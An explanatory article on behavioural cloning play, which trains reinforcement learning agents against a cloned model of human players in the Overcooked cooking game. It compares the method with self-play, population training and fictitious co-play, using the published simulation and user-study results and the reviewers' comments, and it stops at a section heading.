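# Behavioural cloning play: training agents against a model of human players, and what the human data costs

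## Why agents trained with copies of themselves cooperate badly with people

Behavioural cloning play is a method for training an AI agent to work with people it has never met. Researchers first record people playing a cooperative game and fit a model that predicts a player's next action. They then use this model as the partner of a second agent, which improves by reinforcement learning, i.e. by trying actions and collecting a numerical reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) published the method as PPO_BC, which combines the abbreviations for proximal policy optimisation, the learning algorithm, and behavioural cloning. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "behavioural cloning play", or BCP, and used the method as a baseline for one that uses no recordings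 of people.

Recording human players takes time and money, and some games don't require it. An agent can reach a superhuman level at chess, Go or poker by playing against copies of itself. The same method works poorly when the agent has to cooperate with a person, and behavioural cloning play is one response to that problem.

### Policies, returns and best responses

In a two-player common-payoff game, both players act, the state of the game changes as a result, and both receive the same reward. Neither can gain at the other's expense. A policy is the rule by which a player acts: for every situation, it gives a probability to each available action. If the agent follows policy π and its partner follows policy ρ, the expected return is the total reward that the pair would collect on average:

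J(π, ρ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the shared rewards at successive timesteps. The discount factor γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Carroll and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99.

The return depends on both the agent and its partner. A best response to a fixed partner ρ is the policy π that maximises the return J(π, ρ). In self-play, neither player is fixed, because the agent controls both, and training searches for the pair of policies with the highest joint return. That objective doesn't include any player outside the pair, so a high self-play score is evidence of how well the two copies play together, but little evidence of how well the agent would play with other partners.

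### What a human mistake costs

Carroll and colleagues explain the difference between competition and cooperation with two small game trees. In each, the AI chooses left or right, and then the human does.

In the competitive tree, the human tries to keep the AI's score low. The AI plans for the worst case. Against a perfect opponent, going right would score 3, which is more than it could get on the left, so it goes right. The human then takes the wrong branch, and the AI gets 7.

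In the cooperative tree, both players want a high score. The AI assumes the human will pick the best branch available, so it goes left, where a payoff of 8 is possible. The human makes a mistake here too, and both players get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

The example generalises. Write (π\*, ρ\*) for the pair of policies that ideal self-play would find, and J for the agent's own return. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, J(π\*, ρ) ≥ J(π\*, ρ\*) for every opponent ρ. In a common-payoff game the inequality reverses, so J(π\*, ρ) ≤ J(π\*, ρ\*) for every partner ρ. The self-play score is therefore a guaranteed minimum in the zero-sum game but an upper limit in the common-payoff game, and the theory does not bound how far below that limit the agent will score with a human partner.

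Two apparent counterexamples are the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, where teams of humans and agents trained by methods similar to self-play did well. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these teams may have done well because of the agents' individual skill, which can be enough to beat other teams even when teammates coordinate poorly.

### Conventions

Cooperation can fail even when neither partner makes a mistake. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes two robots on a collision course that can avoid each other if both swerve left or both swerve right. Self-play settles on one of these options at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time, although each robot never crashes with its own copy. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, because all optimal policies for one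 side do equally well against an optimal opponent.

Left or right is a convention, one of several equally good ways to divide or order the work. A convention works only if both partners follow it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, never the tenth, and scores 1.0 with itself. Two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, so they average 0.11. Two strangers who thought about each other's position would both pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest, and score 0.9.

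Hu and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for the task these strangers face, which is to cooperate without having trained or practised together. Their definition is narrower, since it assumes that the partner has also prepared to meet strangers. Work on human partners, including that of Strouse and colleagues, drops this assumption because members of the public who play a game have not prepared in this way. The agent's best choice depends on its partner. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the lever game, the best response to a crowd of self-play agents is to pull one of the 1-point levers, even though it seldom pays. The best lever to pull with human partners has to be found by observing what people do.

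In larger games the conventions become harder to spot. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, exchange hints and try to build stacks worth up to 25 points. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would guess. To measure how much such conventions hurt play with unfamiliar partners, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents separately with the same self-play algorithm. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other.

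They also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play with a published self-play agent. The agent had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with siblings that differed only in their random starting values. With the club members it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended early because the pair had used up its three lives. The players' modest skill must explain some of that drop, but not all of it, because the same people averaged 15.75 with a second agent whose training had discouraged arbitrary colour conventions. The score with siblings also shows that agents can cooperate well among themselves and still be poor partners for people.

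Strouse and colleagues argue that population play, which trains a group of agents together in random pairings, helps less than one might hope because a shared reward pushes the agents towards playing alike. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still describes self-play agents that commit to arbitrary conventions and fail with partners from other training runs.

### Overcooked as a test

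Carroll and colleagues wanted a game in which coordination is hard and reinforcement learning works well, so they built one based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, take it out with a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, and they aim to deliver as many soups as possible within a time limit, which was 400 timesteps in the 2019 tests. Each player has six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the cook faces. Strouse and colleagues built their own version, with tomatoes in place of onions.

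Both players can see the whole kitchen. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives this as a reason for using the game, because any difficulty then comes from the partner's behaviour, not hidden information.

A kitchen scene from the 2019 paper illustrates the cooperative game tree. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, and the agent stands in front of a pot that still needs an onion. Given the distances, the fastest plan is for the human to turn back and fetch the onion while the agent fetches a dish and serves the soup. The human naturally goes for a dish instead. An agent that plans for an optimal partner also goes for a dish, so neither fetches the onion.

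The game has five standard kitchen maps, or layouts, each posing a different problem. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents separately on each layout and then tested every pairing. The table shows each layout's problem and the agents' average scores. The last column comes from a second set of agents, which also trained only in self-play but started their practice games from a wide range of situations.

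| Layout | What it tests | Agent with its own copy | Agent with a separately trained one | Separately trained, varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving in a tight shared space without collisions | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work when one cook is close to the ingredients and the other to the serving area | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Going round a ring in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise | 214 | 96 | 198 |
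| Forced Coordination | Handing things over, as one cook has the ingredients and dishes and the other the pots and serving area | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | Finding out that passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round it | 163 | 59 | 140 |

On the first two layouts, separately trained agents work together as well as copies do. On the other three, they lose between a third and two thirds of the score. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the loss to distribution shift (a difference between the situations in training and those in use), a simpler explanation than clashing conventions. A self-play agent sees only the situations that it and its copy create. A new partner with slightly different timing or a different route leads it into situations it has no training for, and it may stall completely. To test this explanation, the researchers collected situations from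 games between different agents and used them as starting points for self-play. The agents' scores together rose steeply, even though they never trained with each other and so could not have built up common conventions.

The evidence for this explanation is strong on Forced Coordination, where a gap of 61 points shrank to 8. It is weaker on Coordination Ring, where scores doubled but a gap of 71 points remained between playing with copies and playing with strangers. Two directions of travel are equally good in that layout, so some of the remaining gap may well be a real clash of conventions. The experiment also involved no human players. Gessler and colleagues did play against the agents that Carroll's team had put online, and found that leaving plates on several counters was enough to make an agent stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion.

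Carroll and colleagues informally observed both problems when self-play agents played with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only one of the two pots. People use both, so an agent would wait at its pot while its human partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, the agents had learned one direction of travel for each part of the job and kept walking into anyone coming the other way until the person gave way. Strouse and colleagues also found in their own recordings that people spend most of the game standing still, which a self-play agent's copy rarely does.

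Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination, but researchers have kept using it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, reports a study in which 73 people played on the Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring layout.

### Cloning a human player

If one could predict accurately what a person would do in every situation, Hu and colleagues observe, coordinating with people would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. Behavioural cloning is among the simplest ways to get them. It treats the recordings as a long list of pairs, each made up of a situation s and the action a that the human took in it, and trains a policy π_θ, usually a small neural network with adjustable weights θ, to predict the action from the situation. With N pairs, training lowers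 the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the action the human took. If it gives that action a probability of one half, the pair adds 0.69 to the sum; at one in twenty, it adds 3.0. Guessing uniformly among the six actions of Overcooked would add 1.79 per pair, so a useful clone has to average less than that.

The formula does not include the game's reward, so a clone copies hesitation, detours and bad habits along with good play. A stand-in for a human partner should have these flaws, though they would be defects in an agent meant to win. The clone's quality also depends on its recordings, and its predictions can be badly wrong in situations they do not cover.

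Researchers disagree about whether agents need to train with a model of human players. Carroll and colleagues hold that they should, even if the model is crude, because a partner that plays perfectly or just like the agent is a worse guide to what people do. Strouse and colleagues hold that sufficiently varied simulated partners make human data unnecessary. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains an agent with many frozen self-play agents of different skill levels. A third view is that training should combine a little human data with varied simulated partners, which Strouse and colleagues suggested might produce stronger partners than either method alone.

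## Training against a cloned human: the method and the case for it

Carroll and colleagues tested the hypotheses that agents trained only with other agents would do much worse with human partners, and that using human data in training would improve them significantly. They chose the simplest human model they could, reasoning that if a naive model helped, more sophisticated ones would too.

By 2019, researchers in human-robot interaction were already building robots that plan using a model of an imperfect human partner. The open question was whether a human model, even a poor one, is still worth having when the agent is a neural network that learns from millions of timesteps of play.

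An earlier method, observational self-play by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, also uses recordings of the players an agent will later meet. It trains the agent with both imitation and self-play, and assumes that those players have already settled into a stable way of playing that the agent only has to join. Carroll and colleagues wanted to allow for people who make mistakes and have no settled strategy, so they used imitation only to build the human model and trained the agent with reinforcement learning alone.

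### Recording people and fitting two clones

The researchers built a web version of their game and recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People played the five layouts in pairs, in a fixed order. A full game lasted about 1,200 timesteps, three times as long as the games in the later tests.

The researchers removed games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. In Cramped Room, the minimum was 220 points, or 11 soups. A lone cook can't deliver anything in Forced Coordination, so the minimum there must have been set some other way. Because of this filter, the clones represent pairs who cooperated at least passably, not everyone who signed up.

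| Layout | Usable games | Minimum score for a usable game | Training timesteps over which the clone replaced self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | 220 | 0.5 to 3 million |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | 280 | 1 to 7 million |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | 150 | 2 to 6 million |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | 160 | no self-play |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | 180 | 1 to 4 million |

For each layout, the researchers split the games at random into two halves. They cut every game into two recordings, one for each player, which gave about 36,000 pairs of situation and action per layout, or 18,000 per half. They then fitted one clone to each half, using 85% of the data for learning and the remaining 15% to check the clone's predictions. The agent trained with the training clone as its partner, while the held-out clone was used only in the tests, as a stand-in for an unfamiliar person.

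About 15,000 examples are few for a neural network, so Carroll and colleagues gave the clones a hand-designed summary of 64 numbers instead of the raw map. Most of the numbers give the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the dispensers, the serving area, and the nearest pot in each state from empty to ready. The rest record the player's own position, the direction the player faces, and whether there is an empty counter alongside. This lets the model apply what it learns in one part of the kitchen to another, because a dish dispenser two tiles to the player's left is recorded the same way in both.

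The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and gives a probability for each of the six actions. It has about 8,700 weights, which is tiny for deep learning. The researchers also tried a more elaborate method, generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network learns to tell the imitator's play from the human's. They dropped it because it produced worse human models in preliminary experiments.

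The researchers fitted each clone five times from different random starting values. For each layout, they then chose one training clone and one held-out clone by hand, looking for a pair in which the held-out clone scored slightly higher. A clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies, so testing with a slightly better partner than the one used in training mimics the move from a clone to a person. This makes the test more realistic, but it also makes the choice of test partner depend on the researchers' judgement.

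The clones sometimes repeated the same action indefinitely without effect, for instance by walking into the other cook. The researchers added a rule that makes a clone take a random action once it has been stuck in the same position for three timesteps. The rule may cut some natural pauses short, since a person waiting for soup also stays in one place, but the researchers noticed no significant side effects.

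When each clone played with a copy of itself, most scored about as well as an average human on Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They scored much lower on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

### Making the clone part of the game

The training clone stops learning before the agent starts. Its behaviour is then fixed, and the researchers treat it as part of the kitchen environment.

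Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from situation s to situation s′ when the agent takes action a and its partner takes action b. The clone picks b with probability π_BC(b | s). Adding up over all the actions the clone might take gives a rule that no longer mentions a partner:

T_BC(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_BC(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Training against the clone is a one-player game. Suppose the clone, playing the other cook, is standing in a gap the agent needs to pass through, and that it steps aside 70% of the time in this situation. To the agent, the gap is a passage that opens with a probability of 0.7. The agent can learn whether to wait or go round, just as it learns how long the soup takes to cook.

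The policy with the highest return in this one-player game is, by definition, the best response to the training clone. The same formula explains what goes wrong in self-play. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, commented that training with the wrong kind of partner is like training with the wrong transition rule (NeurIPS, 2019). The agent learns to act well in a kitchen that behaves differently from the one it will enter. The reviewer was not surprised, in theory, that an accurate human model would beat self-play, but an experiment was still needed to find out how much an inaccurate model would help.

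Carroll and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After the agent plays a batch of games, PPO estimates how much more or less reward each action led to than the agent would normally get from that situation. This difference is the action's advantage, written Â. PPO then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

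A few lucky games could push the policy a long way in a bad direction, so PPO limits the size of each change. If r is an action's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises the average of

min( r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the researchers set ε at 0.05. Once an update has raised a good action's probability from 0.40 to 0.42, raising it further before the next batch does not increase the formula's value. Each batch contained 12,000 timesteps, equivalent to 30 games at the test length of 400 timesteps.

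The agent receives more information about the kitchen than the clone does. Its input is a stack of 20 grids the size of the map, each marking one kind of fact, such as the player's position or the objects on the counters. The clone's input was limited to 64 numbers because there were few recordings of human play to learn from, while the agent has plenty of simulated games.

Early in training, an agent acts almost at random and rarely completes all the steps needed to deliver a soup, so it has little reward to learn from. To speed up learning, the researchers gave it small extra rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup is cooking and taking soup out of the pot. They reduced these rewards steadily to zero during training, leaving only the points for deliveries.

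### Why training starts in self-play

The obvious procedure, letting a new agent learn by playing with the training clone, failed on most layouts. A competent clone can deliver soups without help, so the agent collects reward while doing very little. Its first clumsy attempts to join in are likely to get in the clone's way and lower the score. The agent therefore settles into a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different one would do much better. Carroll and colleagues found that such agents never developed good playing skills and left the work to the clone.

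In self-play there is no competent partner to rely on. If the agent does nothing, neither does its copy, and neither scores. The researchers therefore began with pure self-play and then shifted gradually to the clone. At timestep t, the share of self-play was

w(t) = (t₁ − t) / (t₁ − t₀)

between the start of the shift at t₀ and its end at t₁. Before t₀ the share was 1, and after t₁ it was 0. In Cramped Room, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 timesteps. Halfway through the shift, at 1.75 million, it played equally with its copy and with the clone, and from 3 million onwards it played only with the clone.

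Forced Coordination needed no self-play, because the clone cannot score alone there and the agent has to learn its share of the work from the start.

The whole procedure, which the researchers repeated separately for each layout, looks like this:

```
games    ← recorded human games, minus short and very weak ones
A, B     ← random split of games into two halves
clone    ← behavioural cloning on A
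held_out ← behavioural cloning on B

agent ← new network
repeat:
    w ← current share of self-play (1 at first, falling to 0)
    for each game in the batch:
        partner ← copy of agent with probability w, otherwise clone
        play the game and record situations, actions and rewards
    update agent with PPO        # the clone does not change

test agent with held_out
```

By the end of the shift in Cramped Room, the agent had played more than 150 times as many timesteps as the people had. Behavioural cloning play gets this much training from a small set of recordings, but all the additional play is with the same clone. More training therefore brings the agent closer to the best response to that clone without adding information about people.

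### Scores with the held-out clone

For the first tests, Carroll and colleagues paired the held-out clone with five kinds of agent:

- a self-play agent;
- an agent from population-based training, a form of population play in which three agents train in all possible pairings and a copy of the best one, with slightly altered training settings, periodically replaces the worst;
- the training clone itself, as an example of pure imitation;
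- the BCP agent;
- a reference agent, trained in the same way as the BCP agent but with the held-out clone as its partner.

The reference agent had trained with the same partner it was tested with, so its score shows roughly how well an agent could do with that partner. The researchers averaged scores over 100 games of 400 timesteps each and trained each reinforcement learning agent with five random seeds. They also tested each agent from both starting positions, which matters most on the two layouts where the cooks have different jobs.

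The self-play and population-based agents did very well with partners of their own kind but far worse with the held-out clone, where they struggled even to match pure imitation. Imitation fell well short of the reference agent. The BCP agent beat both the self-play and population-based agents and came closer to the reference. Imitation usually scored between those two agents and the BCP agent.

A sceptic might say that self-play agents score less with the held-out clone simply because it is a weak partner. The reference agent makes it possible to check. Write SP for the self-play agent, R for the reference agent and H for the held-out clone. The self-play agent's drop in score then has two parts:

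J(SP, SP) − J(SP, H) = [J(SP, SP) − J(R, H)] + [J(R, H) − J(SP, H)]

The first bracket is the score lost because the partner is imperfect, since even an agent trained for exactly this partner scores less with it than two self-play agents score together. The second bracket is the further loss from training for a different partner. If the sceptic were right, it would be close to zero. It was large, so much of the loss was avoidable. The remaining gap between the reference agent and the BCP agent arises because the training clone does not exactly match the held-out clone.

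The reference is an estimate, because PPO doesn't always find the best response. In one starting position on Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the clone outscored two agents paired together. This couldn't happen if self-play were ideal, because its score would then be an upper limit. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the role the clone played is hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

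The researchers also tested an agent that plans instead of learning. At each timestep it calculates a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, carries out the first step, observes what its partner does and plans again. The calculations were feasible on only two layouts. The planner scored higher when paired with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did with theirs, but with the held-out clone it scored far below a planner that was given the clone's exact policy. Replanning did not help because every new plan assumed an optimal partner, and the clone moved much more slowly than an optimal partner would. A planner that relied on the training clone instead got stuck in loops.

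The simulations may not show how well BCP works with people. The two clones were trained on data from the same pool of players, with the same features and the same type of network. The researchers thought the training clone was probably closer to the held-out clone than to a real person. The simulations therefore show what BCP can achieve with a fairly good model of its partner, while the user study tests it with a poorer one.

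### Scores with people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one type of agent (self-play, population-based or BCP) on all five layouts, in the same order as in the original recordings. The study did not include the pure imitation agent.

The BCP agents scored higher than both alternatives on three layouts and about the same as the better alternative on the other two. An analysis of variance over all the games, accounting for the layout and which cook the person played, found a significant effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and would be around 1 if agent type made no difference. In pairwise comparisons, the BCP agents did significantly better than the self-play agents (p = .01) and the population-based agents (p < .01).

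The advantage was smaller than in simulation. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the error bars in the submitted version were clearly separated on only two layouts and asked whether the test distinguished between layouts. The published test pools the layouts, so it supports the claim that BCP is better overall but does not establish an advantage on any particular layout.

It also treats 224 games from 60 participants as independent observations, but games by the same person tend to resemble each other more than games by different people. The p-values are therefore probably somewhat too small.

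Which games to count is a more serious question. The researchers removed 41 of the 300 games after reviewing them by hand: 15 with BCP agents, 15 with population-based agents and 11 with self-play agents. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people watched the agent or got in its way instead of making a real effort to cook. Participants knew their partner was an AI, and the researchers suspect these people were trying to find out where it would fail.

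With the uncooperative games included, the BCP agent still did significantly better than the population-based agent (p < .01), but its advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant at the .05 level (p = .06). The paper reports p < .01 for the overall effect in this second analysis too, but its F(2,250) = 4.10 corresponds to p ≈ .018.

A good argument for leaving these games out is that the study measures how well an agent cooperates, and someone who blocks its path on purpose isn't cooperating. The researchers also removed a similar number of games for each agent, which makes it less likely that the selection favoured one of them. But they decided which games to exclude after collecting them, and in practice an agent would meet some people who test its limits. The advantage over population-based training holds whether or not these games are included, but the advantage over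 self-play, which matters more to the argument, is less certain.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the effect may be smaller with human partners because people adapt during a game, which the held-out clone cannot do. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-based agents always carried a finished soup to the serving area by the same route, even when a person stood in the way and another route was free. People learned this and kept out of the way. Such adjustments help a rigid agent most, so human partners narrow the gap between a good agent and a bad one.

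They also offer a speculative explanation for the uneven results across layouts. BCP needs both a good clone and successful reinforcement learning. It had both on Cramped Room, on Coordination Ring and in one of the two positions on Asymmetric Advantages, where the human-agent team outscored pairs of humans as well as the other agents. In the other position on Asymmetric Advantages, the reinforcement learning went badly and produced an agent that left most of the hard work to its partner. Starting in self-play had evidently not fixed that problem everywhere. On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a poor model of people, so the agent had trained with a partner that played differently from the humans it later met.

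This account fits the clones' scores with their own copies, which were lowest on those two layouts, but it is hard to confirm from five layouts. As one reviewer pointed out, people may also have improved with practice from one layout to the next. Every group played the layouts in the same order, so practice can't explain the differences between agents, but it may explain some of the differences between layouts.

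The agents in the user study also differed a little from those in the published simulations. After seeing both sets of results, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulations, but they did not repeat the study with people. This may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

### How the BCP agents played

Average scores don't show what an agent does differently after training with a clone. Carroll and colleagues watched the games and described some patterns, but they again offered these as speculation and didn't count how often the patterns occurred.

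The main difference was flexibility. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents waited at one pot, while the BCP agents used both and chose between them depending on the state of the kitchen. This makes sense because the clone had learned from people who used both pots, so an agent that ignored one would have lost points in training.

In Coordination Ring, the BCP agent sometimes led and sometimes followed. When it carried a dish to collect a soup, it took the shorter route even if a person was coming towards it. When it carried onions to the pots, it tended to take whichever direction suited the person's route. Its reward had no term for leading or following, so it must have learned both habits because they earned points with the clone.

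One thing it could not learn was to make use of a partner's ability to adapt, because the clone never adapts.

### The argument for human data

According to Carroll and colleagues, every agent trained with a partner in effect has a model of that partner, even if its designers didn't build one. A self-play agent learns to act as if its partner were a copy of itself, and a BCP agent as if its partner were the clone. The question is then whether the copy or the clone better predicts what a person will do.

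They checked this by measuring how well each policy predicted the human players' actions in the user study games. The clones did reasonably well. The self-play and population-based policies did badly, and often gave a very low probability to the action the person took. To limit the loss for a single action to 6.9, the researchers treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This mostly lowered the losses of the self-play and population-based policies, so the real gap was wider than the reported one.

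This supports the first half of the paper's conclusion, that even a crude human model, with known weaknesses in unfamiliar situations, is a better basis for training than assuming that people are optimal or resemble the agent. It does not prove that better prediction caused the higher scores, because the BCP agents also differ from the self-play agents in other ways, including the variety of situations they encountered in training.

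Reinforcement learning with the clone also beats using the clone directly as the agent. The clone is a reasonable baseline, although a reviewer questioned it because the agent's job is to work with a human, not to act like one. People can cook together in this game, so an agent that plays like a person could be a good partner, and the clone had already matched or beaten self-play in the simulations. Using it directly also takes less computation, because it needs no reinforcement learning.

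The clone copies people's faults, whereas the BCP agent learns to earn points despite its partner's. The scores in simulation were mostly consistent with this. The evidence with real people is indirect, because nobody in the user study played with the clone. On some layouts, the BCP agent and a person scored significantly more than two people did. Carroll and colleagues argue that an imitator typically cannot outperform the people it copies, so the BCP agent would have beaten the clone on those layouts. The comparison is slightly unfair to the human pairs, whose scores come from the first 400 timesteps of much longer games. Had the games ended there, the pairs might have rushed to deliver one last soup, though the researchers expect the effect to be small.

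The reviewers mostly accepted the findings but disagreed about how new they were. One rated the paper highly for its sustained test of the idea that self-play is insufficient for cooperation. Another said that several earlier works in robotics had already shown the value of modelling a human partner, and found both the idea and its execution simple. According to that reviewer's later comment, the authors replied that the earlier work concerned planning, while theirs concerned newer deep learning methods. They had also run an experiment comparing their approach with a common assumption in the earlier work, that people act optimally apart from some random noise. The reviewer found the response reasonable and welcomed the experiment. According to the NeurIPS (2019) meta-review, all the reviewers rated the contributions highly and were content with the reply.

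A third reviewer wanted larger user studies in more varied environments and guidance on when a human model is worth having. Recordings of people are often difficult to obtain, so it would help to know in advance whether they are worth collecting, but results from five small kitchens aren't enough to determine that.

Carroll and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to their argument, that training with the clone might improve the agent even if the clone resembled no human, because it acts more randomly than a self-play partner and so leads the agent into more varied situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, but it became harder to dismiss when Gessler and colleagues later traced most failures with new partners in Overcooked to situations missing from training.

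## The case for doing without human data

If a clone helps mainly by leading the agent into more varied situations, simulation could supply that variety without recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues built their method on a closely related idea, that agents cooperate badly with strangers because they have trained with too few kinds of partner. They also object to human data because it is expensive to collect and may raise privacy concerns.

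"Collaborating with Humans without Human Data" argues that training partners should vary in convention and in skill, because a good agent goes along with whichever convention the other player clearly prefers and is useful to beginners as well as experts. Self-play produces both kinds of variety. Separate training runs can settle on different conventions, and in every run the agent plays badly before it plays well. Fictitious co-play (FCP) saves agents from separate runs at different stages of training and uses them as training partners.

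### How fictitious co-play works

In the first stage, the researchers train 32 self-play agents for a billion timesteps each. The agents have the same network and learning algorithm and differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. The program saves a frozen copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every 10 million timesteps, or about 100 per run. The researchers keep three checkpoints from each run: the untrained first one, the fully trained last one, and the one whose score is closest to half the final score. This gives them 96 partners from 32 training runs.

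In the second stage, a new agent plays each game with a partner drawn at random from this pool. If ρ₁ to ρ₉₆ are the partners' policies, training looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

J_FCP(π) = (1/96) Σᵢ J(π, ρᵢ)

In behavioural cloning play, the sum has a single term, the return with the training clone. In both this method and FCP, the partners are frozen, so only the new agent adapts. This distinguishes FCP from population play, where all the agents learn at once and tend to become alike.

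The agent's input does not identify the partner it has drawn. Suppose that half the trained partners go round Coordination Ring clockwise and the other half anticlockwise. An agent that always went clockwise would keep colliding with the anticlockwise half, so it can raise its average score by watching which way its partner goes and following. With an untrained partner, which contributes almost nothing, it does best to cook alone and keep out of the way. The agent's network has a memory component, so it can base its play on what the partner has done earlier in the game. The agents that Carroll's team trained had no memory.

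Strouse and colleagues gave all their agents, including the BCP agent, the same network and learning algorithm, and trained each to play all five layouts. Differences in the results should therefore come from the training partners.

### What seeds and checkpoints contribute

The researchers then changed the pool to see which kinds of variety mattered. One version of FCP used only the 32 fully trained agents. Another varied the partners' networks as well as their seeds, so that some had a memory and others didn't, and some had layers 16 units wide and others 256. A third combined both changes. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540-timestep games with partners the agents had not trained with.

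| Test partner | FCP | Fully trained partners only | Varied networks | Varied networks, fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out clone | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 60 self-play agents of differing seed, network and skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing past checkpoints from training cut the number of soups FCP delivered by more than half with the held-out clone, and to almost none with untrained agents. Varying the networks recovered some of this loss but added nothing when the checkpoints were included.

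The number of training runs mattered less. With three checkpoints from each run, the agent delivered 8.4 soups with the held-out clone when the pool came from 4 runs, 10.6 with 32 runs and 10.8 with 128. Twelve partners of mixed skill from four runs were much better for training than 32 experts from 32 runs. In Overcooked, at least, variety in partners' skill seems to help more than variety in their conventions. This fits Gessler and colleagues' view that most of the layouts have straightforward solutions and few alternative conventions.

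These scores might exaggerate the value of weak training partners, because the held-out clone itself played poorly on Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. But the checkpoints were just as important when the agents played with people.

FCP also outscored BCP when paired with the held-out clone. This is surprising because BCP had trained with a clone of the same design. However, the researchers had only five recorded games per layout to divide between the two clones.

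### The study with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each played 20 one-minute games, four on each layout, with partners trained by different methods. After every second game, they rated their preference between their last two partners on a five-point scale. They earned a fixed $4 plus 10 cents for each soup. The bonus averaged $6.74, or a little over three soups per game. It gave people a reason to cook, whereas some participants in the 2019 study had apparently preferred to test the agent's limits.

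In the table, t is the size of a difference divided by its standard error. A value of about 2 is just large enough to be significant at the .05 level in a single comparison.

| Comparison | Soups delivered | Participants' preference |
|---|---|---|
| FCP over BCP | t = 7.8, p < .001 | t = 2.0, p = .047 |
| FCP over population play | t = 8.2, p < .001 | t = 2.5, p = .011 |
| FCP over self-play | t = 12.3, p < .001 | t = 4.9, p < .001 |
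| FCP over FCP without past checkpoints | t = 14.4, p < .001 | t = 3.0, p = .003 |
| BCP over self-play | t = 4.5, p < .001 | not reported |
| BCP over population play | no significant difference | t = 3.1, p = .003 |

FCP had the highest average score and did about as well as the other methods, or better, on every layout. The evidence that it beats this version of BCP is strong (t(1707) = 7.8, where 1707 is the degrees of freedom, which reflects the number of games analysed). Unlike the 2019 analysis, this one accounts for the similarity between games played by the same person.

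The same study is good evidence for human data when the alternative is self-play, and clearer evidence than the 2019 study gave.

The preferences are less favourable to FCP than the scores are. People preferred it to BCP only narrowly, and on Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination they sometimes preferred another agent. They also preferred BCP to population play, although the two delivered about the same number of soups, so they evidently liked something about BCP's play that didn't raise the score.

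In the recordings, FCP moved in 35% of timesteps, and it moved more than the other agents on every layout except Forced Coordination. This suggests that people blocked its path less often, which may help explain why it did well. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to walk round, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

In kitchens with two pots, the researchers measured how unevenly each player used them, on a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot used). People scored 0.14 and FCP scored 0.11. All the other agents, including BCP, strongly favoured one pot. Carroll's team had seen their BCP agents use both pots in Asymmetric Advantages, so the BCP agent in this comparison may have been a weaker example of the method.

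### Is it the randomness or the resemblance to people?

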